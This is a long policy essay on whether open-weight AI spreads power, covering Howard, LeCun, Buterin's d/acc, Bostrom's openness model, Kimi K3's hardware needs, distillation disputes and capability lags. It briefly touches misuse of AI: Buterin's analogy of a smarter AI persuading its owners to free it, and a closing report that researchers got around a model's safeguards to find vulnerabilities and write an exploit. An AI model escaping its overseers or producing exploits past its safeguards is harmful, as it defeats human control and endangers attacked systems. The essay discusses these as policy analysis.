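Howard said explicitly that the fourth step is conditional. If AI turned out to be just another significant technology, he thought the proposed rules would be unnecessary and might benefit big companies, but society could tolerate that. He argued that the rules would do harm in the case that worries safety advocates most, by making that case worse.

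Howard stayed closer to the 2015 case than any other later writer, keeping all five of its premises. He answered the worry about misuse by arguing that most people are not "Bad Guys" and will use AI to create and protect, which is almost what Altman told Levy about Dr. Evil. He compared sharing AI with the Enlightenment's bets on universal education and the vote. He added to the 2015 case the claim that restriction itself concentrates power.

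Howard also addressed compute, the weak point Sutskever had noticed in the distribution premise in 2017. He wrote that the world used more computing capacity for games than for AI, and that volunteers could pool their machines to train open models, as they had for scientific projects such as Folding@home. He argued that this possibility would also make limits on compute fail, because enforcing them would require surveillance of every personal computer.

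Howard's premises conflict on one point. He estimated that training a leading model cost about $100 million and noted that the smallest of the world's 2,000 largest companies had $7 billion in yearly revenue. Most governments could pay too, and he thought weights were easy to steal. If he was right, thousands of organisations could have the full model, and none would have a monopoly. The public would still be shut out, which is unfair and may be dangerous, but this would be very different from rule by one company.

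He also conceded that an open model can never come with the safety guarantees of a closed one, since anyone can retrain it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *AI #179 Part 2* (2026) that a law therefore cannot both deal with catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks and let everyone post any open model, regardless of what the government concludes about the model.

Howard proposed to avoid this by regulating use. He wanted the law to punish those who do harm, to require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and to make that infrastructure more secure. If a benchtop DNA printer could produce a dangerous pathogen, he wrote, securing all such printers would be a big job, but a smaller one than restricting all the world's computers. That seems right, but the printers have to be secure before a model that can exploit them is available, and punishment does little to deter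 people who don't expect to be caught. Howard thought there was time, citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative general AI by 2043 below 1%.

### LeCun, Mozilla and the control of information

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made an argument that assumed much less about the technology. On 29 October 2023 he accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" to capture regulation. He told safety advocates, including his fellow deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, that they were giving the lobbyists ammunition. If regulation killed open-source AI, he wrote in a passage that DailyAI quoted, a few companies on the American West Coast and in China would control AI platforms and therefore "people's entire digital diet".

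LeCun's argument implicitly assumes that people will come to get most of their information through AI systems. Whoever owns those systems would then decide what people read and hear, so he concluded that a ban on open models would endanger democracy and cultural diversity. His concentration premise differs from Altman's. Altman feared an AI that could overpower everyone else's, whereas LeCun feared owners who could slant the answers of ordinary chatbots. LeCun's argument works without superintelligence, and it doesn't need the counterbalance premise because it doesn't rely on other AIs to defeat a dangerous one.

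LeCun still accepted the premise that AI can be controlled. In June 2023 he had called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). In his October posts he denied that AI was a natural phenomenon beyond human control, according to Futurism, and called corporate control of AI the real catastrophe, according to The Decoder. He had not changed his mind by 2026, when he told the United Nations' Open Source Week that fears of AI were overblown (*On the importance of Open Source AI*, 2026).

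Other researchers replied that big companies keep control of AI even when they give models away. Their reasons, as set out by Knight (2023), are that the data for advanced models is often secret, Google and Meta maintain the two most popular software frameworks for building them, a single training run can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and only rich companies can afford the human labour that refines the result. This is a strong objection to the expectation that open weights will create many equal competitors. It is a weaker objection to LeCun's point about information, because a newspaper or university that dislikes the slant of a downloaded model can retrain it for far less than it would cost to build one. To retrain a closed model, it would need the owner's permission.

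LeCun also signed the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, published that October. Its more than 1,800 signatories included Maria Ressa, the Nobel-winning journalist; Bruce Schneier, the security expert; Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister; the founders of the French AI company Mistral; and Midha of Andreessen's firm.

The signatories granted that criminals can abuse open models but said the same is true of proprietary technology. They argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer and that hasty regulation can concentrate power, and they concluded that safety requires openness. They expected outsiders who can examine a system to find its faults. They did not appeal to inevitability or claim that good users would contain bad ones. Zuckerberg also relied on scrutiny nine months later. He asked for a comparison with existing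 tools too, as Mozilla and its allies had in March 2024 when they urged the US Commerce Department to judge open models by their marginal risk.

The signatories said they held different views on how to manage and release open-source AI, so the statement did not commit them to publishing the weights of any particular model. Someone who supports withholding the most dangerous weights could have signed it, and Howard's opponents could have accepted much of it. Scrutiny also offers limited protection. An outside researcher may discover that a model helps with cyberattacks, but people who have already downloaded the model will still have it, and somebody still has to fix the systems it can help attack. Buterin later complained that moderate supporters of decentralised AI paid too little attention to this kind of defence.

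### Why Buterin doubts that many AIs are enough

Buterin shares the decentralists' dislike of central power but not their confidence in AI. He treats AI as a new kind of mind that may overtake human abilities, and he cites a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers put the chance that it would kill everyone at 5–10% on average. He thinks the controllability premise fails once AI is much more intelligent than its owners. As an analogy, he asks readers to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old. Given enough time to talk, most adults could probably persuade the child to sign a paper setting them free.

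Buterin warns against concentrated power as strongly as OpenAI's founders did in 2015, and he is more specific about the mechanism. Past tyrants had limited attention, had to delegate to officials, and relied on soldiers who could refuse to fire. AI could take over the surveillance and the fighting. Buterin observes that OpenAI served more than 100 million customers with about 500 employees, and he fears that similar tools would let a 500-person elite, or even a five-person board, rule a country permanently.

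This leads most decentralists to "polytheistic AI", a world in which many people and companies develop many AIs and none becomes far stronger than the rest. Buterin prefers that to a single dominant AI but thinks it is unstable. His evidence comes from Ethereum, whose community tries to prevent any one program from running most of the network. The leading program, Prysm, fell from above 70% of the network to below 45%, but only because people worked to reduce its share. Many markets drift towards monopoly if left alone. AI could do so faster, he argues, because a self-improving system may pull ahead quickly, and then nobody would be strong enough to restore the balance. Even if the balance among superintelligent AIs were stable, humans might end up as their pets.

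Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, gives a reason to be less pessimistic. Weaker AIs could form coalitions against one that threatened to dominate, as states have done. Whether this would work depends partly on how much cyberwarfare favors attackers and on the physical limits to self-improvement. Millidge therefore partly defends the counterbalance premise against Buterin's objection, but only under conditions that Altman never mentioned.

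Buterin also reconsidered delaying advanced AI, an option that the inevitability premise had ruled out. In polls on three platforms, he asked whether people would rather see advanced AI delayed for everyone by ten years or monopolised by one body with a ten-year head start. The monopolist was a company, a government or a multinational body, depending on the poll. Delay won all nine polls, seven of them by at least two to one. The polls were small and respondents chose to answer them, so they are weak evidence of wider public opinion. But he took them as a sign that licensing schemes were unpopular because they hand AI to a few. He wondered whether people might prefer a ban on the most advanced research combined with compulsory open source for everything below the limit. He did not think a delay could last forever, because someone would eventually build superintelligence unless a world government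 stopped every small group.

### Defence first

Buterin proposes d/acc, which stands for "decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", where "differential" means speeding up some technologies more than others. He contrasts it with e/acc (effective accelerationism), whose supporters want faster technological progress in general. His argument can be put in four steps.

1. Spreading a powerful technology gives more people the means to attack as well as to defend.
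2. Where attack is easier than defence, the result is constant risk of catastrophe, or a strong protector who takes over and never leaves.
3. Putting one authority in charge from the start is no solution, because the authority may itself be the source of the danger.
4. People can choose which technologies to develop first, and some of them help defenders much more than attackers.

He concludes that people should accelerate those technologies, in forms that work without a trusted authority. His favourite example is Switzerland, which could leave so much power to its cantons partly because mountains made it hard to invade. The open Eurasian steppe was hard to defend, and he regards its political history as a failure.

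This turns the founders' reasoning around, since Buterin thinks defence has to be fairly easy before wide distribution is safe.

The defences he has in mind are often mundane. To protect people from disease, he wants filtered air, cheap tests and vaccines that any modern clinic can make from published instructions. He wants hardened operating systems and secure chips in phones to protect against hackers. He also likes Community Notes as a defence against deception. This system on X attaches corrections to posts when users from across the political spectrum find the corrections helpful.

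Such measures can stop an attack without anyone identifying the attacker. Suppose each person with a new virus would normally infect three others. If filtering the air prevents half of those infections, the number falls to 1.5. If masks and staying at home prevent 40% of the rest, it falls to 0.9, and the outbreak shrinks. No defender needs an AI as good as the attacker's, whereas Brockman and Zuckerberg both had to make the counterbalance premise conditional on defenders having one.

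The argument depends largely on whether such defences exist for each kind of attack and arrive in time. Buterin draws hope from smog and the ozone layer, problems that one generation of technology caused and a later one solved through deliberate effort. But those problems worsened over decades, and plenty of people survived to work on them. For some dangers, the equivalent of an air filter is not obvious. An AI can learn to persuade by testing many messages to see which work, but a tool that protects people from persuasion has to tell good reasons from bad ones.

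In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin took up the criticism he had found most compelling, that there may be too little time to build defences. If general AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, as some safety researchers believed, the world can't finish its defences first, and somebody must slow the dangerous work down. Howard had advised waiting because he expected to have decades, but Buterin was willing to plan for five years.

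His first answer was legal liability, mainly for users, since they decide what an AI does. Users often lack the money to pay for a catastrophe, so he would extend liability to the companies that build models or offer them as a service. He admitted that this works poorly for open models, but thought the strongest models would probably be closed anyway. This is an odd assumption for a supporter of openness to rely on, and it leaves the plan weakest if open weights succeed. His more original idea was to also hold the owners of hijacked equipment liable. A laboratory or power company would then have a reason to secure its machines, regardless of who published the model that attacked them.

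If liability proved too weak, he would build the means to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that stopped it from running unless three international bodies, at least one with no military ties, provided signatures each week. Each signature would cover all the machines, so the bodies could not switch off one country's machines and spare another's. Ordinary laptops would not need the chip.

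This scheme is the best published answer to Howard's claim that limits on compute require surveillance of everybody. Volunteers with gaming machines could keep training models, but they would have only part of the few per cent of computing power that Buterin is content to leave running. The scheme gives three institutions great power. Since all three must sign, any one of them could stop almost all industrial AI, but none could reserve the technology for itself, which is what the concentration premise warns against.

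Buterin regards both measures as stopgaps because he expects laptops to be able to do in about five years what supercomputers can do today. He supports openness, from vaccines to personal AI assistants that run on their owners' machines, but wants to use those five years to build defences. He still disagrees with accelerationists, and in a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026) he debated Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc, on whether anyone can or should steer AI's progress.

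### Dissidents and local models

The human-rights version of the case focuses more on who can read a user's questions than on the future of AI. Alex Gladstein, who trains activists with the Human Rights Foundation, made it in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026), which the Journal of Democracy published in November. He imagines a dissident in Iran, India or Thailand who has one night to plan a protest and needs AI to finish in time. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, her plans go to a company's computers. Employees or spies might steal them, and the government can ask the company for them. She may also be unable to pay for the service, since closed models generally require a card from a bank the company trusts. A model on her own laptop avoids all these problems. Gladstein argues that because authoritarian states already use AI for surveillance and censorship, activists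 can't do without it and therefore need open weights.

He keeps the concentration premise but applies it to states and companies together, since a state can obtain a company's records and use them as a weapon. His distribution premise is more literal than anyone's in 2015, because the dissident must physically have the model. His argument requires only that she get her work done unseen, not that she match or contain the government's AI. An old model will do if it is good enough for that work.

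Gladstein concedes that the models people can now run on a phone are too weak for the personal agents activists need, and that local AI is at an early stage. Much larger models, such as Meta's Muse Spark Open, won't fit on an activist's laptop. If she rents a server to run one, she has to trust the server's owner, although open weights let her choose a host in a country her government can't reach.

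Gladstein overstates the opposition when he writes that the top American AI companies are against open weights. OpenAI and Google had signed the July letter supporting them, and Amodei opposed a ban. Midha's observation about China is also awkward for the decentralist case. If the leading open models come from Chinese companies, a dissident may depend on software whose makers answer to the Chinese government. She can run it on her own machine without it sending them any data, but they still chose what it learned.

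Tim Scott disputes the broader claim that open weights move power from corporations to the public. In *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (2026), he argues that the July letter would embed AI more deeply in the economy and public life without changing who owns it. This is a good objection to the claim about economic power, but it does not address the dissident's need for privacy. Her more immediate problem is that the police can download the same model, retrain it to search intercepted messages and run it on far better hardware, and no company can refuse them access.

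## What a released model gives to those who download it

The advantage that better hardware gives the police over a dissident is one case of a general problem, which Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher known for his work on the risks of advanced AI, described soon after OpenAI's launch. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016), he used "openness" mostly to mean publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas as they appear, which is roughly what OpenAI had promised. He reasoned that once all developers have the same algorithms, they can differ mainly in compute and data.

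### Scarce hardware or scarce ideas

If hardware is the main limit on developers, openness gives more power over AI to those who are already rich, because they can buy more chips. Bostrom didn't think this was necessarily bad, since many countries have computing power and governments can control it to some extent. He thought a single company or small group was more likely to stumble on a decisive algorithm than to acquire most of the world's chips, so sharing algorithms guards against a sudden monopoly. But the advantage to the rich should have worried OpenAI's founders, because they feared Google, which had more compute than almost anyone.

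The other possibility is that the world already has enough hardware and lacks only some ideas. A laboratory that works in secret then has to find all the missing ideas itself, which heavily favours large laboratories. If everyone publishes, a small group can build on what others have found and may need only the last idea. Bostrom illustrated this with a model that he called too simple to be realistic.

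Suppose advanced AI requires k separate ideas, and each researcher finds any given one at an average rate of r per year. After y years, a lone researcher has a particular idea with probability

p = 1 − e^(−ry).

A group of n researchers who share everything with each other has it with probability

q = 1 − e^(−rny).

Success takes all k ideas, so the lone researcher succeeds with probability p^k and the group with probability q^k. The group's advantage is (q/p)^k.

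If ry = 0.1 and the group has ten members, p is about 0.095 and q about 0.63, so the group is 6.6 times as likely as the lone researcher to find a single idea. If AI requires five ideas, the group's advantage is 6.6 to the fifth power, or about 13,000. The group has a 10% chance of success and the lone researcher about one in 128,000. If other people have already published four of the five ideas, the group's chance rises about sixfold, to 63%, while the lone researcher's rises more than 12,000-fold, to almost 10%.

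On these assumptions the distribution premise looks very good, because publication helps small players most. But if the last idea sets off a very fast jump in ability, openness makes it more likely that some tiny group gets there first and takes control of the future, which the founders wanted to prevent. Bostrom did not know whether hardware or ideas would be the bottleneck, so he could not say whether openness would strengthen or weaken those already in power.

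The model leaves out compute. It also compares the chances of succeeding by a given date, whereas in a race it matters who succeeds first. If both have ten times as many years to work, the group's advantage for five ideas falls from 13,000 to about ten, but only because the lone researcher has had time to catch up, and by then the group has probably been finished for years.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, expected hardware to be the bottleneck. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he replied to Alexander's attack on OpenAI's plan by arguing that the first human-level AI would need more computing power than all but a few institutions have. Those institutions could use their AI to earn money and spend it on more intelligence, so latecomers would fall further behind. He expected "a few large AIs", rather than many equal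 ones, to shape the world. Events have supported Hibbard's view of compute, and Alexander wrote in 2026 that early critics had not foreseen compute's role.

Hibbard nevertheless supported open source AI. He wanted the public to be able to see what the few powerful systems were doing, citing Volkswagen, which could lie about its emissions software because the code was a trade secret. His case for openness does not depend on the distribution premise, but it doesn't carry over easily to open weights. An engineer can read a program and find the lines written to cheat, but weights are billions of numbers with no such lines. A company can also publish one model and use another.

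### From papers to weights

Anyone who downloads a model's weights gets, for free, the result of training that the developer has already paid for. Readers of OpenAI's research in 2015 would have had to repeat the training on their own machines, which became hopeless for most of them once a competitive experiment took hundreds of processors. Sharing weights rather than ideas therefore made part of the distribution premise sound again, and Zuckerberg and the decentralists had a better claim to be distributing power than OpenAI's founders did.

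A hospital that downloads the weights can run the model on its own computers and keep using the same version for years, even if the developer goes bankrupt or replaces the model. Researchers can record what happens inside the network as it produces each word, which they can't do through a closed model's interface. Anyone with suitable machines can also train the model further. For example, LMSYS (2026), a group that develops software for running language models, trained the downloaded weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 for 12 hours. This raised its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, from 13 correct answers out of 30 (43.3%) to 23 (76.7%). The starting score is surprisingly low for such a strong model, probably because of the test settings, so the result is stronger evidence that outsiders can retrain K3 than that the training made it more capable.

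### Running Kimi K3

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Storing each weight in fewer bits makes the files smaller but the weights less precise. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists the released precision as MXFP4, a 4-bit format. Moonshot trained the model for this format from the fine-tuning stage onward, so users do not have to shrink it themselves and risk making it worse.

Stored at 4 bits (half a byte) each, 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes. An Nvidia H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so ten of them could just hold the weights. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the actual download at 1.56 terabytes, which takes twelve chips. The MXFP4 format accounts for some of the difference because it stores an extra 8-bit number for every 32 weights. That adds a quarter of a bit per weight and brings the total to about 1.49 terabytes. The rest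 probably comes from parts of the model that Moonshot stored at higher precision.

The model also needs working memory for the text it is reading and writing. vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a guide to running the model with a popular free program, describes a setup of two servers with eight H200 chips each. The chips have 2,256 gigabytes of memory in total, which leaves roughly 700 for working memory once the model is loaded. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends 64 or more chips with fast connections between them to serve the model efficiently.

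K3 needs less computation than its size suggests. Most of its weights are in 896 small networks called "experts", and the model picks 16 of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). It uses 104 billion weights at a time, less than 4% of the total. But all the experts have to stay in memory, because the next token may need different ones. A company can spread the cost of that memory across thousands of customers, while someone running K3 alone has to pay for all of it. The later K3.1 Pro has the same dimensions, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), so it is no easier to run.

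Howard hoped that volunteers could pool their gaming machines. Storing K3 would take 65 volunteers, each with an expensive gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory. They would have to pass intermediate results over home internet connections for every token, which would be very slow. Smaller models are the practical choice for most people, though they are less capable. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models on an index that combines many tests. The best open-weight model that fits on one server is ten points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip is 23 points below. In the report's survey of 1,411 developers, 27% named the cost of infrastructure or compute as a challenge in using open models, more than any other problem.

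Training a successor takes far more hardware than running K3. A common rule of thumb is that training requires six calculations per active weight for each token of training text. Moonshot has not disclosed how much text it used. If it was 30 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a model of this size, the initial training took about 2 × 10^25 calculations. Sixteen H200s running at 40% of their top speed would need more than 90 years to repeat it, not counting the experiments that come before a successful run.

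People who download K3 can use and modify a powerful model indefinitely, but they depend on Moonshot or another rich developer for the next one. This is a weaker position than the founders had in mind when they talked about giving everyone AI. It is still considerably stronger than the position of a closed model's customers, who can lose even the current model if the company withdraws it.

### What developers withhold and forbid

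Missing information about K3's training data, like the need for compute, is an obstacle to building a successor. NVIDIA, which also hosts K3, lists the data's size, collection method and labeling method as undisclosed. Along with the weights, Moonshot published a technical report, some of the fast low-level code that the model relies on, and tools for running AI agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). A competitor can learn a lot from these about how to design and run such a model, but less about what data to train it on.

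The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the usual definition of open source software, published a separate definition for AI in 2024. To meet it, a developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer need not release the data itself, which may be private or under someone else's copyright. People must be free to use, study, change and share the system for any purpose without asking permission.

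Very few well-known models meet this standard. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the required information about data. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, points to a public consortium in Switzerland as an example of how developers can do better. It trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code. Commercial developers have reasons not to do the same. Their choice of data is one of the few advantages they keep after publishing the weights, and a full list might invite lawsuits from copyright holders.

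Even the complete training recipe would not supply the compute needed to use it, so it would mainly help universities, governments and other companies that already have large clusters, much as Bostrom's analysis of scarce hardware suggests. People without such clusters could still check what a model had learned from, which is closer to what Hibbard wanted.

Licences limit what people may do with the weights they download. Willison notes that Kimi K2, released in July 2025, had a permissive software licence with one addition, which required very large commercial users to display the name "Kimi K2". K3's licence is stricter. A business that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates have earned more than $20 million in any 12 months. The technology newsletter Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low" because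 almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. To its credit, Moonshot calls K3 "open weight" and never "open source".

This clause matters because most people will probably use K3 through such a platform. Outlook Business relayed reports that analysts expected few users to run the model on their own machines because of the cost, and that Moonshot was seeking revenue-sharing deals with large cloud companies. When the weights came out, seven companies already offered K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and most charged the same price as Moonshot. Customers could choose a host, but the release had not yet produced the price competition one might expect from a free model.

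People who use a model through a host may also have to accept further restrictions. Databricks, an American data company, forbids customers who use Kimi models on its platform from using the outputs to build or train competing AI systems. The rule has a purpose even though anyone can download the weights, because a model's answers are valuable training material.

### Learning from another model's answers

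Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer writes many questions or tasks, collects the stronger model's answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer may also ask for the reasoning behind the answers, or have the stronger model grade its own model's attempts and use the grades in training. None of this requires the stronger model's weights, so some of a closed model's ability can spread to other models even if its owner never releases it.

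Distillation is common and often legitimate. Meta, for instance, used it to make Muse Glimmer from one of its own larger models. The dispute is over companies that distil a competitor's model in breach of the competitor's terms of use. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with the company's model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories allegedly bought it from resellers who ran large networks of accounts and replaced each one that Anthropic banned.

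Anthropic gave fairly specific reasons for its attributions. Details of the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected almost half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee. Large-scale distillation is more likely to have happened given that two competitors independently noticed the same behaviour. But outsiders cannot inspect the logs, and both companies gain if customers and governments see Chinese models as copies. Fortune (2026) observed that illicit extraction is hard to distinguish from standard industry practice.

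The charge against K3 itself is less well supported. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest model, on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). China replied that its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, 2026, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*). *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quoted researchers who saw no evidence for the allegation and pointed to technical innovations in the model. On 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Anthropic's figures from February can't settle the matter because they concern earlier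 versions of Claude.

The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much a model learned from them. If Claude's answers averaged 2,000 tokens, Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges would total about 7 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of the trillions used in initial training. They could still matter a lot in the later stages, when developers use much less text and good worked examples of programming or tool use are scarce. Without an experiment that trains the same model with and without the answers from Claude and GPT, nobody outside these companies can say how much of K3's ability came from them.

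Amodei argued in a July 2026 statement for Anthropic that distillation uses compute much more efficiently than training from scratch. In his view, it can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the best American ones but cannot make them equal or better. If he is right, the premise that open-weight models give people a share of the power of closed ones depends partly on closed companies continuing to sell access to their models. Better defences against distillation would make the open models fall further behind.

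This dependency seems to be weakening. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* points out that open-weight models are now strong enough to act as teachers, so developers no longer need Claude or GPT for this. The American company Thinking Machines did its own initial training for a model called Inkling, then used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start the next stage. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* emphasises that this was lawful, whereas the terms of GPT and Claude prohibit using their output this way. Thinking Machines still had to pay for the initial training, the largest cost of competing, but the released model saved it from writing all its own examples or asking a closed competitor for permission.

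## Whether open weights spread power

Thinking Machines could build on Kimi's text because it had its own money and chips, which most people who download open weights lack. Power over AI takes at least four forms: using it, setting the terms on which others use it, building the strongest models, and owning compute. OpenAI's founders did not distinguish between these when they warned about concentrated power in 2015. By late 2026, open weights had spread the use of AI widely but had done little to spread ownership of compute.

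### Who uses open models

Mozilla reports that eight of the ten models that processed the most text on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. DeepSeek took first place by number of requests on 3 August, after Google had held it for 51 weeks. But OpenRouter mainly attracts developers who like to switch between models, and its figures exclude, for example, a bank that buys GPT directly from OpenAI.

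SlashData, a firm that surveys programmers, ran a broader study with Mozilla in May 2026. Among developers who add AI to their applications, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But only 51% of those using open models had them in production, meaning in a product that people rely on, compared with 63% for closed models. The two rates were nearly equal at small businesses (53% and 54%), while large enterprises put closed models into production much more often (73% against 57%). Mozilla attributes the gap to poor tools for deploying open models. Closed providers also include standard security certifications by default, which probably matters more to a hospital chain than to a start-up.

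Large companies' spending on AI models seems more concentrated than developers' use of them. Menlo Ventures (2025), an investor in Anthropic, surveyed more than 150 technical leaders and found spending consolidating around a few closed models, with Anthropic in the lead. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, surveyed 100 of the world's 2,000 largest companies for a16z and described "an emerging oligopoly" of model makers. Both firms profit when AI companies do well. Both surveys also predate Kimi K3, so they may understate how much large companies now use open models.

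### How far behind the open models are

The usual measure of who can build the strongest models is the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model reaching it. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single index. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The average lag was four months. This method counts close scores as ties, which favours open models, and Epoch's estimate rises to six months if the open model must score higher. Its previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

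Mozilla got 4.4 months from data on how long a task a model can finish half the time, where the length is the time a skilled person would need. For closed models, that length was doubling every 5.5 months. The lag therefore means that closed models could handle tasks about

2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long. Mozilla found that open models were improving faster, doubling every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, the open models would catch up in about eleven months, but Epoch's slightly growing lag gives little reason to expect that.

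The most recent estimate is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026). He measured the time since a publicly available closed model first matched the best open one on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, at the level of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 from June. K3.1 Pro had been 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears, so lags measured on release day understate how far behind open models usually are. Epoch's daily average better reflects what a user can normally expect.

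These estimates mostly rely on public tests, which developers can practise for. *How far behind are open models?* analysed 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions outsiders can't see. Epoch thinks open-weight developers may tune their models harder to public tests. The lag also varies by field. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated a longer lag for hacking and cyberdefence.

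The estimates of how far open models lag all compare them with closed models that the public can already use, but a laboratory's staff may have a better one. If the open models are L months behind the best public model, and the laboratory reached that model's level d months before selling it, then the open models are L + d months behind the laboratory. For example, if L and d are both three, the real lag is six months. Nobody outside the laboratories knows d, but it is unlikely to be zero. Forlini reported that OpenAI worked closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Each such review adds time in which only insiders have the model. Some systems never reach the public. Epoch lists a Google DeepMind "AI co-mathematician" from May 2026 as unreleased, and has no index score for it. The lag behind insiders matters most for the concentration premise, because a company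 planning to misuse its power would use its best model, whether or not customers could buy it.

The builders of open models have also changed. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) gave a timeline of important open-weight releases. Four of the eight from 2023 and 2024 were American, all from Meta, and two were Chinese. From January 2025 to August 2026, nine of the ten were Chinese, and the exception was OpenAI's gpt-oss. Closed models still led on 1 September 2026, when they took the top four places on the Artificial Analysis index and open ones took the next four. Altman and Musk wanted to prevent one company from having AI to itself, and by this measure no company does. But most of the new competitors are other well-funded companies, many of them in China.

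### Who owns the compute

Compute is much less widely spread than the models. Pilz and colleagues (2025) gathered data on about 500 AI supercomputers for *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They found that companies' share of the total computing power rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, and that the United States had about 75% of it and China 15%. The data cover only about 10–20% of the world's total and are already old for this field, so the exact shares are uncertain, though the lead is large. Joining the leaders is expensive even for a famous researcher. In July 2026 Nvidia invested $5 billion in Safe Superintelligence, the company Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI. Safe Superintelligence said this gave it access to ten times more compute.

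Yet owning more compute has produced a smaller lead than one might expect. Epoch's estimates of training compute, measured in total calculations, can be compared with its index scores.

| Model | Weights | Version released | Training compute | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Closed | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| DeepSeek R1, updated | Open | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142 |
| Grok 4 | Closed | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
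| GPT-5 | Closed | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Moonshot matched Grok 4 half a year later with roughly one eighty-sixth of the compute. Epoch calls its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, but even a large error would leave a wide gap. According to 4o4 AI, Lambert was surprised that the closed models' lead had not grown, given how much more compute their makers have for training and research. Methods improve, and a follower can copy what worked, skip failed experiments and train its model on a stronger model's answers. Compute seems to matter less for matching an existing level than for reaching a new level first or running many copies of a model.

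Lambert thinks the leaders may still pull ahead. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, he says training directly on users' feedback is the first clear technical area that closed laboratories could dominate, because they run the service and see how people respond. People who download a model normally send no feedback to its maker. He expects economics to matter more than technical ability in the long run, since revenue pays for further investment.

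### The shutdown of Claude Fable 5

Customers of a closed model also depend on the government of the country where its maker operates. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, which it gave to selected partners for cyberdefence. On 12 June the US government issued an export-control order requiring Anthropic to cut off both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models remained available.

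The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable's safeguards and make it find software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7, whose weights anyone could download. Every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, but others objected to the shutdown too. About 100 cybersecurity leaders demanded a reversal three days after it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*.

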